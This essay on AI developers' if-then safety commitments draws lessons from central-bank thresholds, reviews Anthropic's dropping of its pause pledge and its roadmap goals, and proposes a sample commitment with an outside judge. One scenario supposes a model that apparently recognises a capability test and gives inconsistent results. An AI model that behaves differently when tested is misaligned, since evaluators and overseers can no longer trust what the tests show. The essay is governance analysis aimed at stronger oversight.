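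Unemployment fell much faster than the Bank of England had forecast, a trend error that arose partly because productivity stayed weak and firms needed more workers to meet demand. The Bank also made a link error. It found that the economy still had spare capacity as unemployment approached 7%, so the unemployment rate was a poorer guide to interest rates than it had hoped.

Both banks had described their numbers as thresholds, not triggers. They had promised not to raise interest rates before unemployment fell to the threshold, but had not committed to raising them once it did. So the Bank of England could leave rates alone when unemployment fell below 7% without breaking its promise, and it did not raise them for another three and a half years.

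But this meant people learned less from what the Bank said. It had presented 7% as a simple guide for households and businesses, and six months later it replaced the number with a broader judgement about spare capacity that few of them could check. The member of parliament Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend" in June 2014, after further mixed signals about when rates would rise.

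AI developers should tie their commitments to a measured condition, as central banks have done, but should not copy the "threshold, not trigger" wording, which lets a bank act once the condition is met without requiring it to. That freedom is harmless if a bank reaches its threshold early and chooses well. But a developer that reaches a capability threshold early is in danger at that moment, so its commitment must require a response.

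The banks also had an advantage over developers because government statisticians measured unemployment, and the banks could not redefine it when the figures were inconvenient. A developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result itself.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023, Anthropic made an if-then commitment to pause both training and release if its safeguards were not ready. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

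The pledge had exceptions from the start, and they widened in the second version, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

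Anthropic removed the pledge on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons. The first was that it could not tell whether models had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

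The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but governments had moved slowly and the United States had shifted its priorities to competitiveness and growth.

The third reason was that Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it had such security could have to pause for years.

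*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the collective-action problem behind Anthropic's revised commitment. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The company was therefore revising its commitment partly because of another forecast, this time about its rivals.

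The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections and to publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It also makes three commitments that depend on competitors. In this table, "highly capable" means past Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What Anthropic promises |
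|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or close to them, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

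In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the table omits the case he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safety measures. Nothing in the table would require Anthropic to delay in that case.

The first two rows also require Anthropic to be confident about companies whose unreleased models it can't inspect. Suppose it has three close competitors and is 90% sure that each one has strong safety measures. If its doubts about them are independent, it is only 73% sure that all three do, which may not count as strong evidence. When Anthropic is uncertain, it has no duty to delay. Under its 2025 policy, by contrast, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed when it was uncertain about its own model.

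### Was it ever a promise?

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the transparency Anthropic added. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain commitments it won't follow.

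They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which by its own account would have left it behind and less able to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risk. The third choice, which they consider the best, was to drop the pledge and explain why.

They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very expensive safeguards or a pause. According to thezvi, Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, thinks it helps that a Risk Report cannot block a release, because the people writing it can then be more candid.

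Critics reply that a promise isn't a real one if its author revises it once it becomes constraining. thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He objects that Anthropic now promises to make strong arguments for safety in some circumstances but also decides which arguments are strong. He suspects that the company will no longer maintain its ability to pause.

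Anthropic's defenders can point out that it always called the policy a living document and that the exception had made the pledge conditional for years. The second point also counts against the company since, as Williams and Freund note, many people thought the pledge was binding and Anthropic failed to correct them. If the exception mattered so much, Anthropic should have stated it prominently in the policy rather than in a footnote.

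Events since February partly counter thezvi's fear about pausing. Anthropic suspended some training in the summer and postponed its next large run in November, although the new policy did not clearly require either. In April, Anthropic had also added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its competitor commitments did not cover. Public opinion may have helped, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the November delay came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community.

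These pauses show that a company can slow down without a binding promise, but Anthropic chose the length of each one, so they don't show that it would pause for as long as the danger required. In his November essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This if-then commitment specifies no test, and thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would know that the condition had been met.

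In November, eight and a half months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, a finding of dramatic acceleration would have called for stronger safeguards or a pause, unless Anthropic used the exception. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic had to delay only if it had the required evidence about its competitors.

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic removed the pledge shortly before it would have mattered, but it did so openly and before the threshold arrived, which is better than waiting until the day it arrived. The dispute might have been smaller if Anthropic had announced the change some months ahead instead of publishing the new policy on the day it took effect.

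### How the public goals have fared

Anthropic's roadmap replaced part of the pledge with dated goals. The company calls them ambitious but achievable, and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. It keeps a public log of every change, so anyone can check what has happened to the goals.

One goal was to build a system that attacks Anthropic's safeguards better than outside hackers do. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, more than two months early. It had compared the system with human competitors on eight questions, against three generations of its filters for biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations.

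Anthropic moved the deadline for another goal, on experimental security projects, from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements first. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, though it had done little work on the physical security controls. It retired a third goal, on checking that its models follow its published principles, after meeting parts of it and finding that one planned check caught nothing new.

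This is a respectable record, and the log is a good example for other companies because outsiders can see which date moved, when and why. But Anthropic graded its own work, and missing a date had no consequence except some embarrassment.

The goals also depend on a forecast. Anthropic's roadmap said AI could plausibly dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and the company expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November 2026, it decided that it had met the threshold. Its deadline for keeping comprehensive records of its AI development was still 52 days away, and the one for broadly improving security was almost eight months away. A goal tied to the threshold would have come due immediately, but these goals kept their original dates.

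### Clauses that allow for a bad forecast

The response to a dangerous ability should depend on a test result rather than a date. Dates are still useful for work that takes a known time, such as building a secure data centre, but the developer should add "or when a model reaches the alert level, if that is sooner". The commitment should fix the version of the test and state the score that counts as the alert level, because a developer that can change the test can move that level without admitting it.

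A default applies when the measurement is late or unclear. Anthropic used one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections even though it had not established that the model needed them. Nine months later, the evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous. During that time, the model would have gone without those protections if the rule had required proof of danger, or stayed off the market if it had required proof of safety.

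Anthropic could adopt this default because the safeguards were ready and, by its own account, reasonably cheap. Developers will probably abandon a default under pressure if it requires something nobody knows how to build. They should therefore name a fallback they can carry out, such as letting only a few supervised staff use a model whose capabilities are unclear.

The developer should schedule work on safeguards by counting back from the early end of its forecast range, as flood planners do, rather than from the central forecast, so that the safeguards are ready when the default requires them.

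Commitments also need expiry dates, since a test or safeguard can become obsolete. The old terms should stay in force until a replacement takes effect, because otherwise a developer could end a commitment by doing nothing. The forecast should expire sooner, perhaps after six months, so that the developer has to recalculate when to start preparing.

A deadline can also force a decision when the developer doesn't know what it will want to do. Anthropic had promised that within six weeks of finishing an internal report on data retention, it would either set a new goal or announce that it would not. It finished the report on March 29, 2026, and announced on May 5, five days before the deadline, that it would not set one. Anthropic has also promised to publish, in January 2027, either a proposed framework on the pace of AI development or its reasons for not proposing one.

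Announcing a change in advance protects people who relied on the old terms. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a change on the day it takes effect. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nobody outside the company has time to object.

Anthropic introduced its threshold for automated research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced both parts in February 2026, and changed the definition again in April and July. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision resolved a real ambiguity by specifying that the threshold is not met if AI help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. But an outsider who sees a definition change four months before a company meets it has reason to want advance notice.

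A developer should be able to strengthen a commitment immediately, but any weakening should take effect only after a notice period at least as long as the lead time for the safeguards. A developer that starts work on safeguards only on the day a model crosses the threshold has to wait the full lead time. If the notice period were shorter, the developer could avoid part of that wait by amending the commitment that same day.

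Someone outside the company also has to decide whether it has met the conditions. Anthropic has moved a little in this direction. Since April 2026, it has needed the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the trust. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

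thezvi accepts that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could abuse it. A judge with a narrow job is less worrying. It might decide only whether a result is above a stated number, whether the agreed safeguards passed their test, and whether the developer gave it the access it needed. An outside judge would also weaken the incentive that Williams and Freund describe, because the company that pays for a pause would no longer decide whether one is due.

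### A sample commitment

This example uses invented numbers and concerns a model's ability to break into defended company networks. The developer signs the commitment on January 1, 2027. The developer's central forecast for reaching the threshold is July 1, 2028, and the early end of its range is January 1, 2028. The safeguards take six months to build.

1. **Measurement.** An outside laboratory runs 20 simulated attacks, using a fixed version of the test. The alert level is one success and the capability threshold is five. The laboratory tests the newest model every three months, and every new model before the developer uses or releases it.
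2. **Response.** The developer does not use, release or further train a model at or above the threshold until its safeguards have passed the judge's test.
3. **Default.** If there is no clear result 30 days after a test was due, or the judge has not had the access it asked for, the model counts as above the threshold. The developer does not use a new model while it waits for the result.
4. **Preparation.** Work on the safeguards starts on July 1, 2027, or when a model reaches the alert level, whichever comes first.
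5. **Expiry.** The forecast expires every six months. The commitment comes up for renewal on December 31, 2028, and its terms stay in force until new ones replace them.
6. **Amendment.** Stricter terms take effect at once, and weaker ones six months after publication.
7. **Competitors.** The developer may end a hold early only if the judge confirms that a competitor has released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. The developer must announce publicly that it is using this exception.
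8. **Judge.** A named organisation with no financial interest in the developer rules on all these points and publishes its rulings.

The next table applies the commitment to three cases.

| | Forecast holds | Threshold arrives nine months early | Tests cannot be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on safeguards starts | July 1, 2027 | May 1, 2027, when a model reaches the alert level | July 1, 2027 |
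| Safeguards ready | January 1, 2028 | November 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Model at the threshold, or treated as if it were | July 1, 2028 | October 1, 2027 | October 31, 2027, after tests due on October 1 |
| Time the developer must hold the model | None | One month | Three months, from October 1 |

If the forecast holds, the safeguards are ready six months before anyone needs them. Suppose maintaining them costs $2 million a month, or $12 million in total. Based on the central forecast, work would start in January 2028. Without the alert-level rule, starting in July 2027 instead would shorten the hold in the early case from six months to three. If the hold costs $200 million a month, that saves $600 million, so the early start is worthwhile if the chance of such an early arrival is more than 2%.

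In the early case, the alert level saves another two months. The developer still has to hold a finished model for a month, which costs $200 million, and its executives may want to change the rules. If they publish weaker terms on October 1, those terms take effect on April 1, five months after the hold ends. If the terms took effect immediately, the commitment would depend entirely on the executives' willingness to lose $200 million.

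In the third case, suppose the model succeeds in no attacks on one run and eight on the next, and the laboratory suspects that the model recognises the test. Without a default, executives and evaluators could argue for months about which run to believe. The default means they can argue only until October 31, and the hold ends when the safeguards pass their test on January 1. The developer may lose $600 million on a model that turns out to be harmless, so it has a strong reason to pay for better tests beforehand.

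The competitor clause reverses the default in Anthropic's current policy. If the judge can't establish what a competitor has done, the hold continues. This will sometimes be unfair to the developer, because a careless competitor is unlikely to open its records to someone else's judge. The clause limits this unfairness by requiring evidence only about a released model, which the judge can test as any customer would.

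The sample commitment would fail if the safeguards did not work. A hold that should last one month could then last a year, long enough for the developer to give notice and weaken the terms. The commitment would still have delayed the model by six months and warned everyone else that the rules were about to change. To make a promise last longer than that, the developer would need to put it in a contract, or a legislature would need to put it in law, so that the developer could not cancel it on its own.
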